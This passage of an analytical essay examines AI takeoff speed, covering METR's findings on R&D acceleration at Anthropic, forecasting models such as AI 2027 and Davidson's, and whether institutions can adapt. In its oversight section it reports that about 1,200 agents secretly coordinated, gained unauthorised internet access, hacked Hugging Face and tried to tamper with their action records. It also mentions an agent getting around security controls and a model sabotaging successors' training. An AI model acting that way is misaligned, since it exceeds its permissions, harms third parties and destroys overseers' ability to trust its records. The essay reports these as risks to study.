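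Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the same link from spending. Older research implies that an extra ECI point is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of a model. If a company spends its money efficiently, the effect on total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. For the effect to reach 15%, that share would have to be between half and all of research spending. No laboratory publishes this share. The 15–30% range is uncertain because it combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models.

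The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much further from sustaining itself, and calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that it would have to be five to ten times as strong. The published calibration implies that it would have to be only about 1.7 times as strong, but counting labour as a third of research effort raises that figure to about five. Much of the gap between the estimates can therefore come from a single assumption about how much people's work matters compared with chips.

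Estimates for one company also leave out what laboratories learn from each other. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that every laboratory can be below the threshold while the industry as a whole is above it. Suppose two laboratories each improve by one point, and each later gains 0.7 points from its own advance and 0.4 from the other's, for a total of 1.1. A calculation based on either laboratory alone would count only the 0.7 points from its own advance.

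### Whether progress has sped up

Rapid progress doesn't prove that the loop is strong, because, as Burtsev points out, money, chips and people can produce it even if AI contributes little. A loop can also pass the threshold well before anyone could see it in the results. In his model, if each round of development takes six months and returns 1.2 times the gain that went into it, an initial advantage takes about two years to double, even with unlimited research capacity.

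The trend steepened in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Anthropic now puts the doubling time at about four months.

Some of the apparent speed-up in time horizons comes from changes to the test. When METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks, the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the measured trend steeper.

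Even the real part of the 2024 speed-up is weak evidence of feedback. Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code until February 2025, so coding agents can hardly have caused a speed-up that began in 2024. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, links the faster trend to the growth of reinforcement learning. It predicts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power and can no longer grow so quickly.

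Time horizons are no longer a good test of that prediction. When a model completes nearly all of METR's tasks, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A true rise from 20 hours to 60 might therefore be indistinguishable from no rise.

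The ECI can still distinguish the best models, and it showed no second acceleration among public models. Epoch AI's data up to September 2026 show a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024. That is roughly in line with the calibration, which predicts about 17 points a year without any speed-up if training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

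Anthropic's own test is whether AI has doubled the company's pace of progress and kept it doubled. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said that AI had sped up its progress significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also thought the overall effect could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

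In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report published with the model in September, Anthropic still found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card's estimate was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

METR then published a more detailed investigation in November. A small team spent 11 weeks examining training compute, staffing, surveys and test results for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by Anthropic's own version of the ECI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

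If the 80% applies to the whole increase, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and would by itself have made progress 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic could then be moving almost twice as fast as before without AI alone having doubled its pace. But these estimates are too uncertain to show whether AI has done so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

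The result depends heavily on the choice of data. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. As thezvi notes, someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The case for continuing acceleration relies on unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. The Indian Express lists three such models whose training finished between July and October 2026.

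Compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so compute accounts for a little over half of the normal rise in scores. If compute's contribution stayed the same, algorithmic progress would have had to become about three times as fast for scores to rise 1.9 times as fast. That would be a remarkable change, and it may partly reflect the kinds of tasks in the benchmarks. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which are also the easiest to make training data for, so the models may have improved less at other work.

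The staff estimated that they were 12 times as productive, but the company's models improved less than twice as fast. Exaggeration probably explains some of this gap. Duplicated work and waiting for experiments could explain more of it, and some of the extra output may have gone into projects that do little to improve the next model. Self-reported productivity is therefore a poor measure of AI progress.

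Outsiders cannot check the most important parts of METR's work. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

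I find the evidence of some acceleration at Anthropic fairly convincing, partly because, according to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find much. It is much weaker evidence that the loop has passed the threshold, because staff numbers and chips were still growing and most of AI's contribution came from helping human researchers. A lasting doubling in the pace of progress would fit a loop well below 1. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks.

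### Amodei and Naam

By the time METR reported, people were already arguing about what the laboratories' figures meant. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down, partly because AI was doing more and more of the work of developing its successors. OpenAI said it was "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher, which it aims to have by March 2028.

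Naam replied to such expectations the same month. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but doubts that even a fully automated loop would lead to runaway improvement. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his reasons. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process. Research has diminishing returns, so each improvement in AI should produce a smaller speed-up than the last, and faster progress will require exponentially more computing power and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress had accelerated.

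METR's report weakens the last of these points, at least for Anthropic, because it covers internal models that Naam could not have seen. The others still stand. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it has cost more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. A company could double its pace for a while by spending far more, even with diminishing returns.

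Dwarkesh Patel expects the loop to strengthen suddenly, as AI's ability in mathematics did. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI does best, where enormous persistence turns up many results that people have missed. Naam doubts that the supply of overlooked improvements would last long enough to sustain an acceleration. Amodei's observation that AI does a growing share of the work is compatible with either view.

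### How the pauses distort the trend

Several interruptions in 2026 make recent progress harder to interpret. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In September, it stopped other training of its most capable models after an agent got around its security controls. It also shelved a model planned for release in October. Anthropic suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

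Even a short delay in releasing a model can make steady progress look uneven. Suppose a company's models improve by a steady 15 ECI points a year, and it releases one every twelve months. It holds one finished model back for two months, then returns to its old schedule, so the next model comes out only ten months later. If the scores were plotted by release date, progress would appear to slow to 13 points a year and then rise to 18, a 40% acceleration.

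Counting unreleased models, as METR did, removes much of this distortion, but a pause in training also affects the research itself. Researchers lose the results of the runs they stop. They may also use the idle chips for experiments, which could recover some of the lost progress in the next model. So neither a slow quarter in 2026 nor a fast one afterwards would be good evidence of how strong the feedback loop is.

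### The figures laboratories could publish

Most of the missing numbers already exist inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues consider three kinds most important:

- How fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside laboratories. The computing power used to train models since 2024 would help outsiders to estimate this, and results at several model sizes would show how many of the gains depend on scale.
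- How research spending divides between staff, data, experiments and running AI agents, and how fast each is growing.
- How much AI contributes directly, such as the share of technical advances that it produces.

The figures for running agents determine how fast total research effort is growing, and so the return to research. They also give an estimate of how much that effort responds to better models. If an extra ECI point has the same effect as running 30% more copies, a laboratory gets 3% more research effort from each point if it spends a tenth of its research budget on running agents, and 15% if it spends half.

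A randomised trial could measure the response more directly. Existing trials mostly compare using AI with not using it, so Cunningham and colleagues want one that tests the benefit of a more capable model. A laboratory could give some research teams its newest model and others an older one. A difference of one ECI point would be hard to detect, but over five points the threshold is a doubling of research output. The laboratory would have to judge that output by whether the improvements worked in its next large model, because using lines of code or the teams' own estimates would reintroduce the earlier measurement problems.

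The measurements would also have to continue through several generations of models. Burtsev argues that diagnosing the feedback loop requires tracking, from one development cycle to the next, how much a better model adds to research and how much harder further improvement has become. He would also measure how long each cycle takes and how far improvements spread between companies. A laboratory can report its own spending and test results, but measuring that spread would require data from several competitors.

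## What simulations and forecasts have predicted, and how they have fared

A forecast of takeoff speed has to combine the returns to research, the supply of chips and the share of the work that AI can do. Three well-known models are attempts to do this, and the result of each depends largely on a number that nobody has measured.

### From a fifth of the work to all of it

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) gives a median estimate of 10^36 calculations to train an AI that can do every cognitive task, using the algorithms of 2020. Davidson guessed that such an AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as one that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks. His model then calculates how quickly developers would cross that gap as spending rises and AI takes over more of the research on software and chips.

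Crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes 5.7 years if the effective compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, and two years if it grows a hundredfold a year. Davidson thought growth would probably exceed fivefold and could reach a hundredfold, partly because companies could quickly devote more of the world's chips to training. He expected AI to speed up AI research modestly at first, by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.8 by the time it could do 20% of the economy's cognitive work. This effect grows as AI takes over more of the research, and in his simulations it shortened the time needed to cross the gap by a factor of about 2.5.

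The table gives his probabilities for the length of takeoff, assuming that human-level AI arrives by 2100.

| Takeoff takes less than | Median requirement of 10^36 calculations | Median requirement of 10^31 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% |

Davidson expected superintelligence less than a year after that, unless people chose to go slower.

The training requirement matters so much because, if it is high, companies use up the easy sources of growth before they reach it. For example, a company can raise the share of its chips devoted to training only until it is using all of them. A high requirement also makes it more likely that AI will master some tasks long before others, which widens the gap.

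Some evidence suggests that the gap is small, and some that it is large. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, which under a standard scaling rule corresponds to only ten times as much training computation. At fivefold growth a year, a tenfold increase would take 17 months. But Davidson suggests that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, with methods that came nowhere near automating the rest.

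The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that Davidson's settings put human-level AI in 2040, but computing power and algorithms both improved faster than he expected. With newer data, his model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Nobody can check his prediction of a three-year takeoff in the same way. Davidson acknowledged in his *Takeoff speeds report* that the share of tasks AI can readily do mostly can't be measured directly, so even the start of the three years would be open to dispute.

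### Fitting several years into one

Davidson and Houlden's later paper for Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), models only what happens after AI takes over all AI research. It holds the stock of chips fixed and replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which raises research labour 900-fold. Three inputs determine most of the model's results.

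| Input | Range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times, median 8 | Researchers' guesses and a simple economic model |
| Returns to research (r) with chips fixed | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 | Past efficiency gains, with adjustments |
| Room left before software reaches its limits | A million-fold to 10^16-fold | Comparisons with human learning, and guesses about what lies beyond it |

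The simulation advances one doubling at a time. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up makes the first doubling take 11 days. The next is shorter if r is above 1 and longer if r is below 1. They lower r by a fixed amount after every doubling, so that it reaches zero when software reaches its limits. They run the simulation many times, drawing each input at random from its range.

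Davidson and Houlden estimated a chance of about 60% that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about 20% that at least ten would. A year of progress here means the recent yearly gain from better software and more chips combined. They attribute half of that gain to software, so three years of progress on fixed chips would require six years' worth of software improvement.

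The feedback loop contributes little to those one-year results. Suppose software progress jumped to its new speed and stayed there. Fitting three years of progress into one would then take a sixfold speed-up. Davidson and Houlden treat every doubling of the speed-up between 2 and 32 as equally likely, so the chance of at least a sixfold speed-up is 60%. The table extends this calculation to their other results.

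| Progress | Time it takes | Their simulation | Constant speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 1 year or less | about 60% | 60% |
| 10 years or more | 1 year or less | about 20% | 17% |
| 3 years or more | 4 months or less | about 40% | 21% |
| 10 years or more | 4 months or less | about 10% | 0% |

Over a year, the simulations that accelerate roughly balance those that slow down. The self-improvement loop greatly affects only the chance of a shorter, faster burst of progress.

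The 60% therefore depends mainly on the initial speed-up, for which the evidence is thin. Five AI researchers guessed that automation of this kind would make overall progress between 2 and 20 times as fast. The geometric mean of their guesses was 5, equivalent to 10 for software alone. When they estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the mean rose to 14, equivalent to 28 for software alone.

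A shortage of chips could make the true figure much lower. If labour and computing power have equal weights in the earlier formula, 900 times the labour makes research 30 times as fast when ρ is 0, 10 times when it is −0.2 and less than 4 times when it is −0.5. At −0.5, three years of progress would not fit into one unless the pace then accelerated.

### Precision and guesswork

Readers of the paper objected that its equations and simulations make guesses look like findings. Davidson and Houlden estimated that better data could make learning at least 3 times and plausibly 300 times as efficient. One critic found nothing in the paper to rule out an upper figure of three million.

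Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because he tried to estimate each input in several ways. With explicit mathematics, he could see what his guesses implied and other people could substitute their own. He accepted that the limits of software are much more uncertain than his range suggested, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. He also agreed to stop describing the paper as a forecast of "exactly" how big an explosion would be. The published version already included a warning that the exact numbers were "obviously not to be trusted".

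Both sides have a point. Davidson and Houlden built a model instead of offering only a verbal argument, so their results could be compared with a constant speed-up. But the comparison shows that their best-known figure is nearly a restatement of one guess. Their broader conclusion is safer. They think progress averaged over a year could easily be three times as fast as before, and possibly ten times, but not thirty times unless researchers find a radically new approach.

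### A century of research in a year

The forecast behind AI 2027, *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), depends less on past returns to research. Kokotajlo and Lifland divided the path to superintelligence into stages and guessed how long people would take to complete each one with a fixed stock of chips and no help from AI. They then guessed how many times faster the work would go with AI's help.

| Stage | Time for people alone (median) | Speed-up at the start and end |
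|---|---|---|
| From superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times |
| From there to an AI researcher far better than any person | 19 years | 25 to 250 times |
| From there to superintelligence in every field | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times |

The central guesses add up to 118 years of human research. If the speed-up rises smoothly through each stage, AI finishes that work in about ten months. The full simulation also included a 15% chance that the first stage would take no time, and it drew the other times from very wide ranges. Its median was about a year. If a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, the 80% interval for superintelligence would run from June 2027 to after 2100.

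If every speed-up were a fifth as large, the ten months would become more than four years. Kokotajlo and Lifland based the speed-ups on their own reasoning and surveys of AI researchers. They assumed, for example, that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast but research only five times as fast, because people would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. Four outside forecasters expected the first stage to take longer, with a median of 0.55 years instead of 0.3. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a warning that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

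The AI Futures Project, where both men work, replaced the model that month. The new version tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the old model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 30% less time than the last. In the new model's median case, each takes 20% longer than the last if only taste improves. Growth in computing power and better coding can still speed up the takeoff, and the project gives a 38% chance that it will be at least as fast as the old median. Lifland himself gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of the full automation of coding, and a 60% chance within three years.

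The revision also moved the forecast date for full coding automation three to five years later. Most of the change came from correcting the equations, not from new evidence. The old model did not properly account for software getting harder to improve, and it left out the need for chips to run experiments. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help before coding was fully automated.

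Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead made a further correction in August 2026. Their *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) added the time needed to train each new AI model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead also gave a 25% chance that steps missing from the forecasting model would rule out takeoffs shorter than six months. The spread of a forecast's simulations understates its uncertainty when corrections can move the forecast by years.

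### What researchers and forecasters expect

Few surveys have covered acceleration directly. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) surveyed eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events, with help from the Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. METR called the survey a pilot, and in groups this small one or two people can change the median a lot.

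METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, which makes 8% look low. But that estimate covers one company and has a wide margin of error, and the deadline is still three years away.

A larger set of interviews shows why AI researchers disagree. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people, mostly from leading AI companies and universities, in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and coming up with good ideas, which they often expected to be harder for AI.

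Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers explained the disagreement by saying they had watched confident predictions of failure turn out wrong, though some also noted that firm believers often leave academia to join the companies. Sceptics said that companies gain from exaggerating. Academics also described a culture that rewards criticism, where talking about an intelligence explosion can damage a researcher's reputation.

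These counts are a poor guide to opinion across the field. Of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited, 25 took part, and the researchers recruited some people because they had published on self-improvement or been recommended by earlier participants. They also defined an intelligence explosion for participants as "exponential growth in AI capabilities" that eventually needs no human help. AI capabilities have arguably been growing exponentially for years, so two people could accept that definition and still expect very different speeds.

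Other well-known forecasts concern when AI will reach a milestone, not how fast it will improve afterwards. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The survey used a demanding definition, which required AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

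The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system building its own successor without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. Even if Clark is right, an intelligence explosion may not follow, because an AI could do all the work and still need a year to build each new model. Clark's forecast and the panel's 2050 forecast could both be right if AI research is automated long before AI can do every other office job.

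### Marking AI 2027

AI 2027 made enough dated predictions for people to check it. In the most detailed check, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own forecast and found that measurable progress had gone at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

A pace of 100% means a quantity changed as quickly as AI 2027 predicted. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. It rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

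The overall mark is between 58% and 66% when averaged by category, and 75% when averaged across the individual predictions, whose median is 84%. The graders preferred to average by category because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power.

One of the results is also ambiguous. METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the AI 2027 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the forecasters had published. Because the published curve contained an error, the first comparison is a fairer test of the model, though the second is a fairer test of the forecast readers saw.

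AI's uplift to research got the worst mark, 17%. One of the graders explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the forecast began. The team had published AI 2027 before METR's trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down. It later estimated that uplift at the end of 2025 was about where it had originally thought uplift was at the start of the year. The AI Futures Project accepts that the mark is arguably too harsh, since uplift did grow during 2025.

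Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Respondents expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached only 81%. AI companies also earned about twice as much as respondents expected.

In August 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead raised their estimate of AI progress to between 70% and 90% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted. Faster progress may explain some of the rise, but they had also stopped counting the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor result on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for the end of that year. They calculated that, at 75% of the predicted pace, by mid-2027 a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI coding tools.

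They found more misses in the scenario's account of politics and security. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, as far as they could tell, and leading American companies had not secured themselves against their own AI agents. AI 2027 also gave its leading company a lead of three to nine months, but the February grading put the real lead among American companies at two months or less.

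AI 2027's prediction that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 got the worst mark, but it may yet prove accurate. METR's November report implies that AI by itself had made Anthropic's models improve about 1.7 times as fast. That figure also includes progress from extra computing power, so AI's effect on software alone was probably larger.

### Gradual or abrupt so far

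Christiano's picture of gradual change fits the progress in AI's abilities better than it fits the economy. AI has been a useful but unreliable research assistant for several years, and its contribution has grown before it could do the whole job. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen at a fairly steady rate since 2024. Several companies have stayed close together. The leading Chinese models trail by about four months on the same index, although Kokotajlo and his colleagues suspect the true gap is larger.

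Christiano's economic test counts takeoff as slow only if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. In 2017 he guessed that each doubling would take about half as long as the one before. If the first one-year doubling began in 2030, the four-year doubling would have had to start by 2026, with output growing about 19% a year. AI was far from adding that much at the end of 2025, when OpenAI's revenue was about 0.02% of a world economy of roughly $100 trillion. If superintelligence arrives around 2030 and transforms the economy at once, takeoff will be fast by Christiano's test even if AI's abilities have improved smoothly.

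Davidson's best guess had been that a couple of the doublings would each take only a third or a quarter as long as the one before. He also thought there was more than a 20% chance that one would take less than an eighth as long.

No small group has pulled far ahead of the rest in weeks or hours, and the close race between companies counts against Yudkowsky's prediction that one group would gain a large lead. But he was describing what would happen once AI could redesign itself. Both he and Christiano would expect benchmark scores, spending and the use of AI in research to rise before then, so these trends do little to settle their argument.

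Christiano and Yudkowsky once gave different odds on a testable prediction, that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In 2022, Christiano gave it about an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Field and colleagues note that an OpenAI model won gold in 2025. That favours Yudkowsky by about two to one, but it is weak evidence because it comes from a single question, which was about mathematics rather than self-improvement.

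### Forecasts of a stage nobody has reached

Almost all the predictions that can be scored so far concern the period before AI does all the research. Forecasters have underestimated computing power and revenue, and overestimated progress on some benchmarks. One forum author's *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It judges three to be on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade.

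None of this tests the takeoff forecasts. AI 2027 predicted an intelligence explosion beginning in 2027, and Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts only when a company has automated all its AI research. A forecaster could predict every company's revenue correctly and still be wrong about whether r is above 1 with a fixed stock of chips.

Since August 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues have also said that their dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible. If governments or companies slow development, a missed date will not show that the model was wrong.

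The initial speed-up will be the first part of these forecasts that anyone can check. If Davidson and Houlden's median is right, software will start doubling about every 11 days soon after full automation, and a laboratory could notice that within a month or two. It would take longer to learn whether r is above 1, because that depends on whether each doubling takes less time than the last. With an r of 1.2, the doublings would shorten so slowly at first that measurement error could hide the change.

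## What pace society could adapt to

A takeoff is slow enough if people can respond to one large change before the next arrives. How long they need depends on the response. Passing a law takes longer than fixing a program, and vaccinating a country takes longer than designing the vaccine.

### Laws and models on one calendar

EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval in May 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began to apply in August 2025. In August 2026, 26 months after the approval, the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that break these rules. New York moved faster with its RAISE Act, which sets safety requirements for developers of the most advanced models. The governor signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

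AI companies release models on a much shorter cycle. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, seven weeks later on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. At that rate, a company would make seven releases between the signing of New York's law and its effective date. However, a full round of improvement takes longer than seven weeks.

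Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress could reach ten times today's pace about a year and a half after full automation. At that speed, what now takes a year would take about five weeks. The table shows how much progress, measured in time at today's pace, would happen during some familiar delays.

| Delay | Length | Progress at twice today's pace | Progress at ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
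| From the 2026 US elections to the new Congress | 2 months | 4 months | 20 months |
| Moderna's covid vaccine, from design to US authorisation | 11 months | 22 months | 9 years |
| RAISE Act, from signature to effect | 12 months | 2 years | 10 years |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, from approval to fines | 26 months | 4 years | 22 years |

Nobody had invented the transformer ten years before the RAISE Act's effective date. Legislators writing rules for AI at that time could not have planned for chatbots, let alone agents that do research.

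Nobody has observed a tenfold speedup. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its earlier rate. If AI in general sped up that much, New York's lead time would cover two years of progress at the old pace, a little less than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Institutions can also act faster than lead times suggest, because legislators often include those delays to give companies time to prepare. The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, weeks before the rules began to apply. But a law that takes effect in time can still fail to address the problem. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting requirements either don't adequately cover how companies use AI in their own research or don't specify which indicators to report. A regulator could enforce them fully without learning how much of a company's research was done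 by AI.

### Vaccines and software updates

Chan and colleagues worry most about threats that speed up more than the defences against them. AI could help design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus then copies itself and spreads, whereas people have to manufacture, transport and inject every dose of a vaccine.

Covid vaccines took much longer to approve and distribute than to design. Moderna had a vaccine design within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020. American regulators authorised the vaccine that December, and at the end of 2021 about four in ten people worldwide hadn't had a first dose of any covid vaccine. An AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved a few days out of those two years.

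Governments could save far more time by building factories and planning trials before an outbreak. They can also slow an attacker, who has to make a virus before it can spread. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, the United States now has a national policy for screening orders of synthetic DNA or RNA for dangerous sequences. Chan and colleagues point out that models capable of helping with biological weapons could appear before adequate safeguards against misuse.

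Software security is a more hopeful case, because attackers and defenders both do most of their work on computers. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems while it delayed work on its next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. However, Anthropic has some of the best models, and it moved staff from other work to help.

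Other organisations would find it harder. Suppose AI finds a flaw in a widely used program and writes a fix within an hour. A hospital installs updates only once a month, because it first has to check that its scanners still work with them. An attacker can compare the old and new versions and work out the flaw the same day. The hospital may be exposed for weeks, however quickly AI wrote the fix. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that slow organisations could hold defenders back even in this field.

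### Oversight and checks on power

Faster automation could also make people worse at catching problems, because they would do less of the research, have fewer opportunities to find problems and gradually lose the expertise to recognise them. Nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably to supervise other AI, and Chan and colleagues say that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee. A misaligned model could sabotage the training of its successors.

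An incident in July 2026 illustrates how oversight can fail. OpenAI told roughly 1,200 AI agents to complete cybersecurity tests separately. Instead, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

The incident caused little lasting harm. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation, so this is best read as an expert's worry. The incident also gave companies a chance to learn from a failure while the agents were still fairly weak. Ord warns that larger jumps in ability between models could remove such chances.

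Faster progress also makes any lead more valuable. A three-month lead over the nearest rival is a modest advantage today, but at ten times the pace it would equal two and a half years of today's progress. Chan and colleagues argue that the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre everyone else. A state might turn a small lead into a decisive military advantage, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that. Within a country, a group with secret access to the best AI might use it to persuade important officials. If AI also ran key government functions, the group would need the cooperation of fewer people.

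The spread of AI to competitors would help preserve these checks, and Chan and colleagues count it among the reasons for hope. But it would also give more people access to dangerous abilities. If a government tried to prevent misuse by restricting the best models to a few trusted users, it would make concentration of power more likely.

### Why society might keep up

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the adoption of those products. They argue that adoption takes decades because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around electric motors. If AI follows the same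 pattern, a tenfold acceleration in AI research would not make offices and hospitals change ten times as fast.

Chan and colleagues accept part of this argument. They say that even AI that outperformed people at everything might not greatly accelerate technology, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory compliance all take time. Cunningham and colleagues add that politics and regulation could substantially slow AI's deployment even if its development were accelerating.

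Slow adoption is a good reason to expect gradual changes in employment, because an employer has to decide to use AI and then reorganise the work. It offers much less protection against misuse or loss of control. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as it is ready, and a criminal can use AI to attack a hospital without waiting for the hospital to adopt it. The criminal may even benefit if the hospital takes years to adopt better defences. Narayanan and Kapoor want most protection against misuse to come from outside the AI model, for example from email filters that catch fraudulent messages, but slow organisations have to adopt those defences too.

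Society would also have more time to adapt if AI became superhuman at a few things long before it became superhuman at everything, which might happen if narrow abilities improved faster than broad ones. Chan and colleagues give mathematics and cybersecurity as examples of abilities that might come early. Superhuman ability in mathematics would be a useful warning to people in other fields, but with cybersecurity, the people who most needed the warning would already be facing attacks.

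AI could also help institutions respond more quickly. Chan and colleagues cite research in which it helped groups find common ground, and they want governments to bring AI safely into policymaking. But consultation, negotiation and elections take up much of the time needed to make a law. They give the people affected a chance to object, so they would still be needed even if AI could draft a bill in an hour.

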